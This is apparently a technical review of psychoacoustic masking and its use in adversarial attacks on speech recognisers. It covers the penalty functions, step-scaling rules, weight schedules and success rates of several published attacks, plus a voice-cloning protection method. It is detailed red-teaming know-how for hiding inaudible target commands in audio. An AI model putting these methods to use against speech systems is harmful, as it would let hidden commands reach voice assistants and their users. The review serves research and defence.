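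Backward masking, the effect on earlier sounds, is much briefer. Painter and Spanias say that significant backward masking usually lasts 1 to 2 milliseconds, and they cite a study in which the threshold was 25 dB lower only 2 milliseconds before the masker than during it. Researchers disagree about how long the effect can last, and results depend heavily on how much training the listeners have had.

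### How audio compression uses masking

An MP3-type encoder saves space by storing sound less precisely than a CD, which uses 16 bits per sample. This adds an error signal, and the encoder uses a model of masking to decide where the error can go. *Perceptual Audio Coding* (Herre, Quackenbush and colleagues, 2025) outlines the procedure. The encoder splits each frame into frequency components and estimates the frame's masking threshold. It then rounds the components coarsely where the threshold is high and finely where it is low, so that the rounding error stays under the threshold if enough bits are available.

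In one frame of pop music analyzed by Painter and Spanias, some parts of the spectrum need a signal-to-noise ratio above 20 dB to prevent audible distortion, while others need less than 3 dB. Some high-frequency components are completely masked, so the encoder can discard them. Estimates for a wide variety of CD-quality recordings suggest that about 2.1 bits per sample are enough if the encoder places its errors well.

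This approach deliberately allows a lower overall SNR so that people are less likely to hear the error. An attacker can do the same, replacing the rounding error with a perturbation that changes the transcript.

The MPEG-1 standard, which defines MP3, includes two example models of masking. Attackers generally use a simplified version of model 1, which the standard recommends for Layers I and II, two simpler formats. It recommends model 2 for Layer III, which is MP3. Model 2 estimates how tone-like a sound is from how well it can be predicted from the preceding audio. It also adjusts its threshold to limit errors that people might hear before a sudden sound. Calling an attack's threshold "the MP3 model" is therefore slightly inaccurate, although both models are based on the same facts about hearing.

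### From a frame to a list of maskers

Qin and colleagues give the full calculation in an appendix and refer readers to Lin and Abdulla (2015), in *Principles of Psychoacoustics*, a chapter of a book on audio watermarking, for more detail. The calculation begins with the short-time Fourier transform. If s_x(k) is the transform of one frame in bin k and N is the number of samples in the frame, the power spectral density (PSD) in decibels is:

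$$p_x(k) = 10\log_{10}\left|\frac{s_x(k)}{N}\right|^2$$

The samples in a file have no fixed sound pressure, but the threshold in quiet and the spread of masking both depend on it. The model therefore has to assume a playback level. Qin and colleagues shift the PSD so that its highest value is 96 dB:

$$\bar{p}_x(k) = 96 - \max_k p_x(k) + p_x(k)$$

They add the same constant to the perturbation's PSD, so the difference between the recording and the perturbation stays the same. Jackson, Yates and Li also use this normalisation in *Perceptually masked audio sub channels and applications*. Painter and Spanias instead describe a fixed reference, under which a tone at the full 16-bit range plays at about 90 dB and quieter recordings play at correspondingly lower levels.

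The model next treats a bin as a masker if its level is at least as high as each neighbouring bin's, above the threshold in quiet, and the highest within 0.5 Bark. The last condition keeps one sound from being counted several times. The masker's level L is the combined power of the bin and its two neighbours, because even a pure tone spreads over several bins. For a tone centred on a bin, including the neighbours adds about 1.8 dB.

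MPEG's version of the model sorts maskers into tonal and noise maskers. Baldussi (1995), in *Digital Audio*, reproduces the variant for lower sampling rates, including 16 kHz. A peak counts as tonal if it is at least 7 dB above certain nearby bins. The model then adds up the remaining power in each critical band and treats the total as a single noise masker. Qin and colleagues instead treat every masker as tonal.

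### The threshold around one masker

Suppose the model finds a masker of level L at b Bark. At the masker's own frequency, the threshold is a little lower than the masker. For a tonal masker, the offset in decibels is:

$$\Delta = -6.025 - 0.275\,b$$

Away from the masker, the threshold falls along two straight lines on the Bark scale. If d is the distance from the masker in Barks, with positive values above it, the spreading function is:

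$$SF(d) = \begin{cases} 27\,d & \text{if } d \le 0 \\ -\left[27 - 0.37\max(L-40,\,0)\right]d & \text{if } d > 0 \end{cases}$$

The masker's contribution to the threshold is L + Δ + SF(d).

For a 70 dB masker at 1,000 Hz, or 8.5 Bark, the offset is −6.025 − 0.275 × 8.5, or about −8.4 dB, which gives a threshold of 61.6 dB at the masker's own frequency. Below that frequency, the threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark, so it is 34.6 dB one Bark down, at about 850 Hz. Above it, the threshold falls by 27 − 0.37 × 30, or 15.9 dB per Bark, so it is 45.7 dB one Bark up, at about 1,165 Hz. A 40 dB tone would therefore be below the threshold at 1,165 Hz but above it at 850 Hz.

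The lower slope has good support. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Spreading in bark scale*, Seeber (2006) traces the two-slope shape to a simple masking model that Maiwald published in 1967 and Terhardt used in 1979. Its lower slope is about 27 dB per Bark. Painter and Spanias give 25 dB per Bark for a common approximation, and Herre and Dick describe a simplified coder that uses 30.

Fixed values for the upper slope vary more. Painter and Spanias give 10 dB per Bark, and the coder that Herre and Dick describe uses 15 dB per Bark. Both values are consistent with the two-slope formula for fairly loud maskers, since the formula gives 15 dB per Bark for a masker at about 72 dB and 10 dB per Bark for one at about 86 dB. For maskers of 40 dB or less, the upper slope is as steep as the lower one.

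The MPEG model uses four line segments instead of two. The table below applies both shapes to the 70 dB masker with the tonal offset and adds a column for the noise offset.

| Distance from masker | Frequency | Two slopes, tonal | Four segments, tonal | Two slopes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Bark below | 715 Hz | 7.6 dB | 10.6 dB | 12.5 dB |
| 1 Bark below | 850 Hz | 34.6 dB | 27.6 dB | 39.5 dB |
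| At the masker | 1,000 Hz | 61.6 dB | 61.6 dB | 66.5 dB |
| 1 Bark above | 1,165 Hz | 45.7 dB | 44.6 dB | 50.6 dB |
| 2 Bark above | 1,355 Hz | 29.8 dB | 38.1 dB | 34.7 dB |
| 3 Bark above | 1,570 Hz | 13.9 dB | 31.6 dB | 18.8 dB |

The two tonal versions agree closely one Bark above the masker, but three Barks above it the MPEG threshold is almost 18 dB higher. The difference also depends on the masker's level. For a 96 dB masker, the two-slope threshold is about 11 dB higher than the MPEG threshold one Bark above the masker. Whether a perturbation counts as "below the masking threshold" therefore depends partly on which approximation is used.

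### Combining the maskers

A frame of speech contains many maskers, and the model adds their effects together. At each frequency, it converts the individual thresholds and the threshold in quiet from decibels to power, adds the powers, and converts the total back to decibels:

$$\theta_x(k) = 10\log_{10}\left[10^{A(k)/10} + \sum_m 10^{T_m(k)/10}\right]$$

Here A(k) is the threshold in quiet at bin k and T_m(k) is the threshold due to masker m. Qin and colleagues describe masking as additive in the logarithmic domain, but the formula adds powers, so two maskers that each give a threshold of 45.7 dB at some frequency together give 48.7 dB. If one contribution is much larger than the others, the total is nearly equal to it. At 1,165 Hz, for example, the threshold in quiet is about 3 dB, which adds almost nothing to the 45.7 dB from the masker. A silent frame has no maskers, so only the threshold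 in quiet remains.

Repeating the calculation for every frame gives a grid of thresholds over time and frequency. An attack can then compare the perturbation's PSD with this grid and penalise any part that rises above it.

### Tonal and noise maskers

For a noise masker, the MPEG offset is smaller:

$$\Delta_{\text{noise}} = -2.025 - 0.175\,b$$

At 8.5 Bark, the offset for a noise masker is −3.5 dB. A 70 dB noise masker there would produce a threshold of 66.5 dB at its own frequency, 50.6 dB one Bark above and 39.5 dB one Bark below. Each value is 4.9 dB higher than for a tonal masker of the same level. The gap between the tonal and noise offsets widens with frequency, from about 4 dB at the bottom of the Bark scale to about 6 dB at 8,000 Hz.

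Treating every masker as tonal therefore lowers the threshold wherever the recording is noisy, as in the sound "s". Qin and colleagues do this to ensure that the recording can always mask a perturbation under the threshold. Their method also lowers the threshold for noise by measuring a masker from only three bins, whereas MPEG adds up all the remaining power in a critical band. Near 1,000 Hz, a critical band is about 160 Hz wide and contains about 20 of Qin and colleagues' bins. If all the bins are equally strong, the combined level of the whole band is 13 dB above that of a single bin, while the combined level of three bins is only about 5 dB above it.

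The tonal offset is much less conservative when the masker is a tone and the perturbation is noise. The model sets the threshold only 8.4 dB below a tone at 1,000 Hz, but the experiment that Painter and Spanias describe required a difference of 24 dB. They note that model 1 assumes a smaller difference than other rules for tones masking noise. The simplified coder that Herre and Dick describe, which also makes no distinction between tones and noise, starts from a difference of 29 dB to cover every kind of signal, though it may later reduce the difference if it runs short of bits. Qin and colleagues' choice is therefore conservative within the MPEG model but not by the standards of the listening experiments. Vowels consist largely of tone-like harmonics, so the problem could arise often in speech.

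Comparing the perturbation with the threshold one bin at a time can miss audible distortion. The ear combines the energy within a critical band, so 20 weak components can be audible together even if each would be inaudible alone. If the threshold is 40 dB across a band of 20 bins, a perturbation at 39 dB in every bin passes the test, but its combined level is 52 dB. An MPEG encoder is stricter because it uses the lowest threshold in each of its 32 frequency ranges to decide how finely to store the whole range.

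### Playback level and pauses

When a listener turns up the volume, the perturbation gets louder but the threshold in quiet stays the same. Suppose a model with a fixed reference assigns a level of 0 dB to the part of a perturbation at 1,000 Hz during a silent pause. This is about 3 dB below the threshold in quiet, so the model classifies it as inaudible. If the listener plays the file 20 dB louder than the reference implies, that part rises to 20 dB, well above the threshold, and only background noise in the room might mask it.

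Normalising the recording's peak to 96 dB reduces this risk, because most people listen to speech at much lower levels. But the high assumed level makes the calculated masking spread too far into higher frequencies. For a 96 dB masker at 1,000 Hz, the upper slope is only 6.3 dB per Bark. If the listener hears that masker at 60 dB, the formula gives a slope of 19.6 dB per Bark. By the same formula, the model's threshold is about 13 dB too high one Bark above the masker, and about 30 dB too high three Barks above if nothing else in the recording masks that region.

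As Qin and colleagues print it, the normalisation takes the maximum over the frequency bins of a single frame. Someone who applied it separately to each frame would raise even the faint background in a pause to 96 dB. Suppose that background is a 1,000 Hz hum that reaches the listener at 30 dB. The model's threshold one Bark above the hum should be about 3 dB, mostly because of the threshold in quiet. If the calculation raises the hum to 96 dB and then scales the resulting threshold back to the listener's level, the threshold is about 15 dB. This would allow a perturbation 12 dB stronger during pauses, when there is no speech to mask it. Taking one maximum over the whole recording avoids this error because the pauses stay quiet relative to the speech.

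Herre and Dick warn that the loudspeaker can also affect masking. Small speakers can have a very uneven frequency response, so they may weaken a low-frequency masker more than the higher-frequency perturbation it is supposed to hide. They can also distort the sound and create new frequencies. For these reasons, designers of practical coders often leave part of the theoretical masking unused.

### Differences between listeners

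A masking threshold describes an average listener, so some people will hear sounds below it. The threshold in quiet is low enough to cover most adults because it represents acute young hearing, but the masking calculation has no such margin. The standard account of masking, as Painter and Spanias explain it, assumes that each listener detects a sound at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio within a critical band, and that this ratio differs from person to person. Training can also affect detection, particularly of sounds that come just before a masker. Coder designers aim for results that even a sensitive, well-trained listener cannot tell from the original, and check them with listening tests.

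Hearing with two ears can also weaken masking. If the masker and the masked sound differ in how they reach the two ears, the brain can use the difference to separate them, which can lower the masking threshold by up to 15 dB at low frequencies. Stereo coders must allow for this. In a single-channel speech file, the recording and the perturbation come from the same place, so this effect would mainly matter for attacks on stereo recordings or attacks that play the perturbation from a separate loudspeaker.

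### Sudden sounds within a frame

The PSD gives one spectrum for a whole frame and does not show when each sound in the frame occurred. This is reasonable for a steady vowel but not for a frame that starts in silence and ends with a burst of speech. The calculated threshold reflects the burst, but the model applies it to a perturbation that may fill the frame. Backward masking covers only the last 1 or 2 milliseconds before the burst, so a listener may hear the perturbation during the rest of the silence.

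Audio engineers call the same fault in compressed music a pre-echo, because the error becomes audible just before a drumbeat or other sharp sound. They reduce it by using shorter frames around sudden sounds and by limiting how fast the threshold can rise from one frame to the next. The calculation in Qin and colleagues' appendix does neither. Its frames are also long, at 128 milliseconds, while the MPEG model's frames at 16 kHz last 32 milliseconds for Layer I and 64 for Layer II.

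Overlap between frames limits this problem. A new frame starts every 32 milliseconds, so most of a long silence also falls within frames that contain no speech and have a low threshold. The protection is weakest just before the speech begins. The last frame to end before the speech may leave up to 32 milliseconds of silence uncovered, and the window function, which fades each frame in and out, gives little weight to samples near the frame's end. A perturbation there could be fairly strong without exceeding the threshold by much in any frame.

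The same blurring does less harm at the end of a word. A frame that contains the end of a vowel and the start of a pause also has a threshold too high for the pause, but forward masking can hide some of the perturbation for 50 milliseconds or more after the vowel ends.

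## How do attacks keep a perturbation under the masking threshold?

Unless an attack accounts for masking, gradient descent adds energy to the perturbation δ wherever it affects the recogniser most, including pauses and quiet parts of the spectrum. The masking threshold θ_x depends only on the original recording, so an attacker can compute it once and use it throughout the attack. Some attacks take smaller steps where δ is already close to the threshold. Others add a penalty when δ exceeds it, and one black-box method changes only sounds that other sounds in the recording already mask.

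### Smaller steps where there is less room

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) attacked Kaldi, a toolkit popular with speech researchers at the time. Kaldi combined a neural network, which estimated the speech sound in each frame, with a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method for assembling sounds into words. Schönherr and colleagues built Kaldi's frequency analysis into the network, so the gradient passed through every frame and frequency bin on its way back to the audio samples. This let them shrink the gradient separately in each bin.

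The room in bin k of frame t is the threshold minus the perturbation's level, p_δ. Schönherr and colleagues add a tolerance λ, in decibels, because they found the thresholds too tight to use unchanged, and they replace negative results with zero:

$$r(t,k) = \max\left[\theta_x(t,k) - p_\delta(t,k) + \lambda,\; 0\right]$$

They rescale these values to run from 0 to 1 and multiply the gradient in each bin by the result:

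$$g(t,k) = \frac{r(t,k) - \min r}{\max r - \min r}$$

Suppose the tolerance λ is 20 dB and four bins have 30, 0, −15 and −30 dB of room, where a negative value means the perturbation is already over the threshold. Adding the tolerance gives 50, 20, 5 and −10 dB, and the last becomes zero. Rescaling these values to run from 0 to 1 gives factors of 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so the bin that is 15 dB over the threshold still receives a tenth of its normal step. A second factor, the threshold itself rescaled to the same range, further reduces the steps in bins with a low threshold.

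The scaling affects only further changes to the perturbation. In the fourth bin the gradient is zero, so the attack stops adding to the perturbation there but does not reduce the existing excess. Steps in one bin also change others, because each sample contributes to many bins and several overlapping frames.

Schönherr and colleagues tested the method on 70 recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, with 500 steps for each. They measured the WER against the target text, so a low figure means a successful attack. They also averaged the perturbation's excess over the threshold, counting bins under it as zero. (Their formula and their description disagree about which sign means "over", but the results fit the description.)

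| Setting | WER against the target | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| Thresholds, λ = 20 dB | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| The same, with forced alignment | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

The first two settings spread the sounds of the target text evenly over the recording. Forced alignment instead searches for the timing that best fits the sounds already there, so the recording needs less alteration and both columns improve.

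With forced alignment, the WER ranged from about 7% at a tolerance of 50 dB to 138% at 0 dB. A WER can exceed 100% when the recogniser returns many words that are not in the target, such as the words actually spoken. Given more time, the attack often succeeded even at strict settings. In another test, Schönherr and colleagues ran up to 5,000 steps on 100 random pairings of recording and text, and counted only exact matches. The attack succeeded on 98 pairings with speech at a tolerance of 40 dB, and on 91 with music at 0 dB, the least successful setting.

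Even at zero tolerance, the perturbation exceeded the threshold on speech by an average of 3.05 dB after 500 steps and 3.61 dB after 1,000. Schönherr and colleagues note that each step adds some noise and advise against combining a very small tolerance with many steps. An attack that succeeds sooner with a larger tolerance often causes less distortion overall.

### A penalty for rising above the threshold

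Qin and colleagues instead made the excess part of what the attack minimises. In 2019 they attacked Lingvo, a Google recogniser that used one neural network to turn sound directly into text. Their total loss has two terms:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{net}} + \alpha\,\ell_\theta$$

The first term, ℓ_net, is small when Lingvo returns the target text. The second is the masking loss, and α sets its weight. For one frame with K frequency bins, the masking loss is:

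$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max\left\{\bar{p}_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\right\}$$

Here p̄_δ is the perturbation's PSD on the same scale as the threshold, and K is 1,025 for Qin and colleagues' frames. Averaging over frames gives a figure for the whole recording. A function of this shape is called a hinge loss because it is flat up to a point and then rises.

Suppose a frame has only four bins, and the perturbation is 22, 10 and 4 dB above the threshold in three of them and 5 dB below it in the fourth. The hinge counts the fourth bin as zero, so the masking loss is (22 + 10 + 4 + 0) / 4, or 9 dB. Without the hinge, the fourth bin would lower the average to 7.75 dB, and an attacker could offset an audible sound in one bin by making an inaudible one quieter. The hinge also lets the attack raise the perturbation up to the threshold in every bin, because energy below the threshold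 adds nothing to the loss.

Qin and colleagues found that optimising the loss in decibels could be unstable, because the slope of a logarithm becomes extremely steep near zero. Their appendix explains that they therefore removed the logarithms and compared the powers themselves. The hinge has the same shape, but the change alters how much each bin contributes to the loss.

If all four bins in the example have a threshold of 40 dB, the 22 dB excess makes up 61% of the loss when it is computed in decibels, but 94% when it is computed in power. In power, the same excess in decibels also adds more to the loss in bins with higher thresholds. Under a loud sound that raises the threshold to 70 dB, an excess of 3 dB adds over six times as much as an excess of 22 dB over a 40 dB threshold. In a silent pause, where the threshold at 1,000 Hz is about 3 dB, an excess of 20 dB adds about 1/50,000 as much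 as the 3 dB excess under the loud sound.

The penalty is therefore weakest in the pauses, where people could hear an excess most easily. Qin and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which partly compensates by adjusting the step size for each sample. But Adam doesn't change how the penalty compares with ℓ_net at a given sample, so faint noise could remain in a pause if it helps produce the target text. Anyone comparing masking losses also needs to know whether they are in decibels or power, because the two scales can rank the same perturbations differently.

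### Two stages and a changing weight

Qin and colleagues found it difficult to minimise the masking loss from the start without limiting the size of δ. An attack that begins with a large perturbation has to bring thousands of bins under the threshold while also fooling the recogniser. If the perturbation starts small, most of those bins are already under the threshold.

They therefore divide the attack into two stages. The first follows Carlini and Wagner's approach, with α set to zero and a cap on the perturbation's peak amplitude that starts at 2,000 units. Every ten steps, the attack checks whether Lingvo returns the target text. If it does, the attack lowers the cap to 80% of the current cap or of the perturbation's actual peak, whichever is smaller. Fourteen successful checks would bring the cap below 90 units. This stage lasts 1,000 steps and produces a perturbation that is quiet as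 measured by dB_x, but it doesn't account for how people hear the perturbation.

The second stage starts from that perturbation, adds the masking loss and removes the cap. Suppose the first stage ends with a cap of 100 units, and the masking threshold would allow 500 units under a loud vowel but only 3 in a pause. With the cap still in place, the attack could reduce the perturbation in the pause but couldn't raise it above 100 units under the vowel. Without the cap, the attack can compensate for the reduction in the pause by adding more under the vowel. The final perturbation can therefore have a higher peak and a worse dB_x than the one it started from, even though more of it is masked.

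The right value of α differs between recordings, so the attack adjusts it during the 4,000 steps of the second stage. It starts at 0.05, low enough to preserve the target text. Every 20 steps, the attack multiplies α by 1.2 if the transcript matches the target. Every 50 steps, it multiplies α by 0.8 if the transcript is wrong. If the attack keeps succeeding for 100 steps, α grows to about 2.5 times its value, whereas if it keeps failing, α falls to 64%. Qin and colleagues check for failure less often to give the attack time to recover the target text before the penalty weakens. In effect, α rises until hiding the perturbation any better would spoil the transcription, then fluctuates around that level.

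The test used 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, with a different target sentence of similar length for each. Lingvo transcribed every altered recording as its exact target, although it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

Qin and colleagues also built examples meant to survive playback in a room, by passing the audio through simulated echoes at each step. They used the masking threshold of the clean recording, which they could compute in advance, rather than that of the echoing version, which changes with every room. They argue that a room multiplies the recording and the perturbation by the same amount at each frequency, which roughly preserves the relation between them. This holds for a single frequency, but a masker at one frequency often sets the threshold at another. If a room weakens the masker more than the perturbation,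 it can make audible a perturbation that was masked in the file.

### A penalty without a cutoff

A different penalty comes from Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, who attacked DeepSpeech. They charge for all of the perturbation's energy, including energy under the threshold, but charge less where the threshold is high. For N frames, with δ_n(f) as the perturbation in frame n at frequency f, the penalty is:

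$$\ell_{\text{percep}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n}\sum_{f} 10^{-\beta\,\theta_n(f)}\,|\delta_n(f)|^2$$

The constant β, which is 0.06 in their experiments, controls how strongly the threshold affects the penalty per unit of perturbation power. If β were 0.1, this rate would be inversely proportional to the threshold's power, and a perturbation exactly at the threshold would incur the same penalty in every bin. At 0.06, a bin with a threshold 40 dB higher can hold only 24 dB more perturbation for the same penalty. The penalty is therefore stricter, relative to the threshold, in loud bins than in quiet ones.

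The formula also contains no logarithm, so it avoids the instability that Qin and colleagues had to work around. Because the threshold never changes, Szurley and Kolter can convert the weights into a fixed matrix for each frame and apply it directly to the samples, so the attack doesn't have to compute the perturbation's spectrum at every step.

Szurley and Kolter combine the two aims as αℓ_net + (1 − α)ℓ_percep and also limit the perturbation's total energy. A lower α puts more emphasis on hiding the perturbation, the opposite of Qin and colleagues' α. Szurley and Kolter describe this as an explicit trade-off between audio distortion and attack strength. They measure distortion with PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a program that compares altered speech with the original and gives it a score of up to 4.5.

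The attack succeeded on all 100 LibriSpeech recordings with "open the door" as the target, both without the penalty (α = 1) and with α at 0.8. The penalty raised the average PESQ score from 3.3 to 4.0, while the SNR fell from 27.9 to 24.1 dB. The perturbation was less noticeable according to PESQ even though it had more energy, because it had moved to frequencies with higher masking thresholds. At α = 0.4 the PESQ score was close to the maximum, and at 0.3 the attack began to fail.

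Szurley and Kolter infer that a listener would hear no difference at α = 0.4, but this goes further than their evidence because they used PESQ to avoid listening tests. Their threshold calculation also normalises each frame separately, which can set the threshold too high in pauses, so the penalty for noise there may be too small.

### One loop in place of two stages

The 2023 paper *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* describes an attack on a recogniser from SpeechBrain, an open-source toolkit. The attack uses a hinge penalty like Qin and colleagues', but minimises it together with the recogniser's loss from the first step. A small initial α of 0.3 replaces their separate first stage, because the attack can find a noisy solution before the penalty becomes important.

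The rule for changing α is also steadier than Qin and colleagues' rule, which depends on whether the attack is working at the moment of a check. The integrated algorithm tracks success at every step and raises α by a factor of 1.1 only after 15 successes in a row. It lowers α only after 100 failures in a row, and never below the starting value. Another factor adjusts the penalty for the length of the recording, so the same starting α suits short and long clips.

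The threshold calculation separates tonal maskers from noise maskers, as the MPEG model does, which allows larger perturbations in noisy sounds than Qin and colleagues' calculation does. The penalty is the mean of the values above the threshold. If the mean covers only the bins that exceed the threshold, the penalty in the four-bin example would be 12 dB instead of 9 dB, and bringing the 4 dB bin under the threshold would raise it to 16 dB.

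The attack succeeded in 95.5% of 200 trials (50 recordings with four target phrases each), compared with 94.5% for a version that penalised the perturbation's energy. This difference of two trials gives little support to the paper's suggestion that the masking penalty makes the search easier. The abstract also claims a better SNR, but the average in the results table is 7.06 dB with the masking penalty and 22.74 dB with the energy penalty. The perturbation therefore has about 44% of the recording's average amplitude with the masking penalty, compared with 7% with the energy penalty. Separating the maskers changes the threshold by only a few decibels, so most of the increase in the perturbation's size presumably comes from the hinge, which does not penalise energy below the threshold.

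This evidence does not show whether one loop is better than two stages. The experiments did not include Qin and colleagues' two-stage attack, and the integrated method also differs from it in the threshold and the recogniser.

### Adding an energy budget

The 2025 paper *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* uses Schönherr and colleagues' scaled gradient to attack speech enhancement software rather than a recogniser. This software removes background noise from a recording, for example in a hearing aid or a phone call. The attack adds a perturbation that makes the "cleaned" output contain a different sentence, chosen by the attacker.

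As in the Kaldi attack, λ shifts the threshold and each bin's remaining room scales its gradient. This shapes the steps but doesn't restrict the perturbation that they add up to. The attack therefore also has a budget ε for the perturbation's norm, the square root of its total energy. After each step, it applies:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right\}$$

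If the budget is 10 and a step brings the norm to 12.5, the attack multiplies the whole perturbation by 0.8, which makes every bin 1.9 dB quieter, whether it was above or below the masking threshold. Researchers call this projection because it moves the perturbation to the nearest point that satisfies the limit.

With λ at 20 dB and no budget, attacks on an enhancement model that maps noisy speech directly to clean speech had an average SNR of only 7.7 dB. A budget of 10 raised the SNR to 12.9 dB, and the attack worked about as well. The WER between the enhanced output and the attacker's sentence was 23% without the budget and 20% with it. Tightening the budget to 3 raised the SNR to 32.5 dB, but the WER rose to 117%, so the attack mostly failed.

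The budget is a hard limit on the perturbation's energy. It guarantees a minimum SNR for each recording, but that minimum is lower for a quiet recording than for a loud one. The perturbation's energy can still be concentrated in bins where the recording masks very little.

### Changing only what is already masked

An attacker without access to the recogniser's gradient can still use the masking threshold. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2022) split each frame of a recording into maskers and maskees, then altered only the maskees. They reasoned that people shouldn't notice changes to sounds they can't hear in the original, but that these changes might affect a recogniser. The attack is untargeted, and its simplest form needs no contact with the recogniser.

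Wu and Rajan tried three changes. The first raises every maskee to the masking threshold, the highest level at which it should remain hidden. The second deletes the maskees, much as an MP3 encoder discards components estimated to be inaudible. Both keep the original phase, which describes how each component's wave lines up in time. The third raises the maskees as in the first, then estimates new phases for the whole sound.

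Phase matters because the perturbation is the sample-by-sample difference between the altered recording and the original. If a component grows from 30 to 40 dB with the same phase, the difference is smaller than the new component, so it stays under a 40 dB threshold. But if a loud masker's phase reverses while its level stays the same, the difference has twice the masker's amplitude, which puts it 6 dB above the masker. The version with new phases can therefore keep every component at its intended level and still produce a perturbation far above θ_x. Its median PESQ score was generally below 3, the score that Wu and Rajan take as good quality.

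The tests used DeepSpeech, the older recogniser Sphinx and Google's cloud service. On 200 Common Voice recordings, deletion in every frame changed the transcript of 90% of clips for DeepSpeech and Sphinx and 80% for Google. Wu and Rajan count even one wrong word as a success, but the average word error rate was between 38% and 50%, so the attack usually caused more than one error. Each example took 2.5 seconds to make.

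The average PESQ score was only 3.13, although a good model of hearing should have found almost no difference if the deleted sounds had been inaudible. One possible reason is that Wu and Rajan treat everything that isn't a masker as a maskee. Under Qin and colleagues' rules, which they adopt, a component within half a Bark of a stronger one can't be a masker, but it may still be loud enough to hear. At higher frequencies, such components could include many harmonics of a voice. When Wu and Rajan changed only the frames that most affected the transcript, the score rose to 4.29. To find those frames, the attacker must silence each frame in turn and submit the result to the recogniser.

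### Using the same loss to protect a voice

People can also add perturbations to their own recordings to hinder voice cloning, in which someone trains a speech synthesiser on another person's recordings. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one method. Recordings from social media rarely come with a transcript, so cloners often use a speech recogniser to produce one. If a perturbation makes the recogniser return the wrong words, the synthesiser learns from speech and text that don't match.

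Zhang and colleagues minimise a sum of three main terms. One makes the recogniser return a chosen wrong text, and another moves the recording's vocal features away from the speaker's. The third adds the perturbation's norm to the hinge loss that Qin and colleagues use. They also cap each sample of the perturbation at 8/255 of full scale, a fraction that comes from 8-bit images. In a 16-bit recording this is about 1,028 units, or −20 dB relative to speech that peaks at 10,000.

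After training on protected recordings, the synthesiser VITS produced speech with a WER of 96%, compared with 8% after training on clean ones. An automatic measure of the cloned voice's similarity to the speaker fell from 0.71 to 0.11. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the masking loss and the norm, the SNR of the protected recordings fell from 18.5 to 12.9 dB and their PESQ score from 1.95 to 1.54. Because both terms were removed together, the test doesn't show how much the masking loss contributed.

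Zhang and colleagues' method has a PESQ score of 1.95, far below Szurley and Kolter's 4.0, even though both methods penalise the perturbation according to a masking threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the masking loss has a small fixed weight and is balanced against two other aims. The update also uses only the sign of the gradient at each sample, so the masking loss affects a sample only when it is strong enough to flip that sign. Zhang and colleagues accept an audible perturbation as long as the recording remains usable, since speakers who protect a recording don't need to hide that they have done so.

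### What a penalty guarantees and what a limit guarantees

The gradient-based methods all use the masking threshold θ_x to shape the perturbation, but none of them ensures that the perturbation stays below it. Any strict limit they impose applies to a different quantity.

| Method | Role of θ_x | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Schönherr and colleagues | Scales the steps | None |
| Qin and colleagues, second stage | Hinge penalty | None |
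| Szurley and Kolter | Sets the price of energy | Total energy |
| *An Integrated Algorithm* | Hinge penalty | Largest sample |
| *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable* | Scales the steps | Total energy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hinge penalty | Largest sample |

Every bin is sure to be under the threshold only if the hinge penalty is exactly zero. Any other value is an average, which doesn't show how the excess is distributed. A masking loss of 0.5 dB could mean that every bin is 0.5 dB over, which would probably make no audible difference, or that 5% of the bins are 10 dB over. In a four-second clip with Qin and colleagues' frames, that 5% would be about 6,400 bins, and they could all lie in the pauses. The penalty makes it easier to find a working example, because the attack can lower α until it succeeds, but how well the example is hidden varies from one recording to the next.

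A hard limit on masking would instead reduce any bin that exceeded the threshold until it met it:

$$\delta(t,k) \leftarrow \delta(t,k)\cdot\min\left\{1,\; 10^{\left(\theta_x(t,k) - \bar{p}_\delta(t,k)\right)/20}\right\}$$

In the four-bin example, this would multiply the amplitude of the 22 dB bin by 0.08 and leave the fourth bin unchanged, giving a masking loss of zero. Because frames overlap, converting the corrected bins back into a single waveform can push some of them over the threshold again. An attack would therefore have to repeat the correction or leave a margin. It would then be certain to satisfy the masking model, but it might never produce the target text.

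Even a strict limit applies only to the threshold the attacker chose to calculate. A perturbation that exactly meets the MPEG model's threshold can still be well above the one Qin and colleagues use.

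## How do attacks compare by masking loss and at -20, -35 and -50 dB?

Attackers calculate the masking threshold in different ways, so masking losses from different papers are hardly comparable. Decibel levels look easier to compare. Carlini and Wagner put clips online at −20, −35 and −50 dB, but nobody appears to have published masking losses for them. The formulas for the two measures still show how closely they should agree, and in a few experiments researchers ran different attacks on the same recordings.

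### The clips at −20, −35 and −50 dB

Carlini and Wagner's page, *Audio Adversarial Examples*, presents the clips in three sets, labeled "50dB", "35dB" and "20dB" for the distortion "between original and adversarial". The labels have no minus sign, but the 50 dB set almost certainly has the quietest distortion, because a perturbation 50 dB above speech would not fit in a 16-bit file. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner's paper, the sets have a dB_x (the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's) of −50, −35 and −20 dB.

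| dB_x | Ratio of peaks | Ratio of peaks, squared | Sentences listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 dB | 0.3% | 0.001% | 3 |
| −35 dB | 1.8% | 0.03% | 2 |
| −20 dB | 10% | 1% | 2 |

In their abstract, Carlini and Wagner describe the altered recordings as over 99.9% similar to the originals. Their mean distortion of −31 dB corresponds to a perturbation whose peak is 2.8% of the recording's. Squaring that ratio, as a comparison of powers does, makes the perturbation look much smaller, at 0.08%. The 99.9% figure would fit if they calculated it this way.

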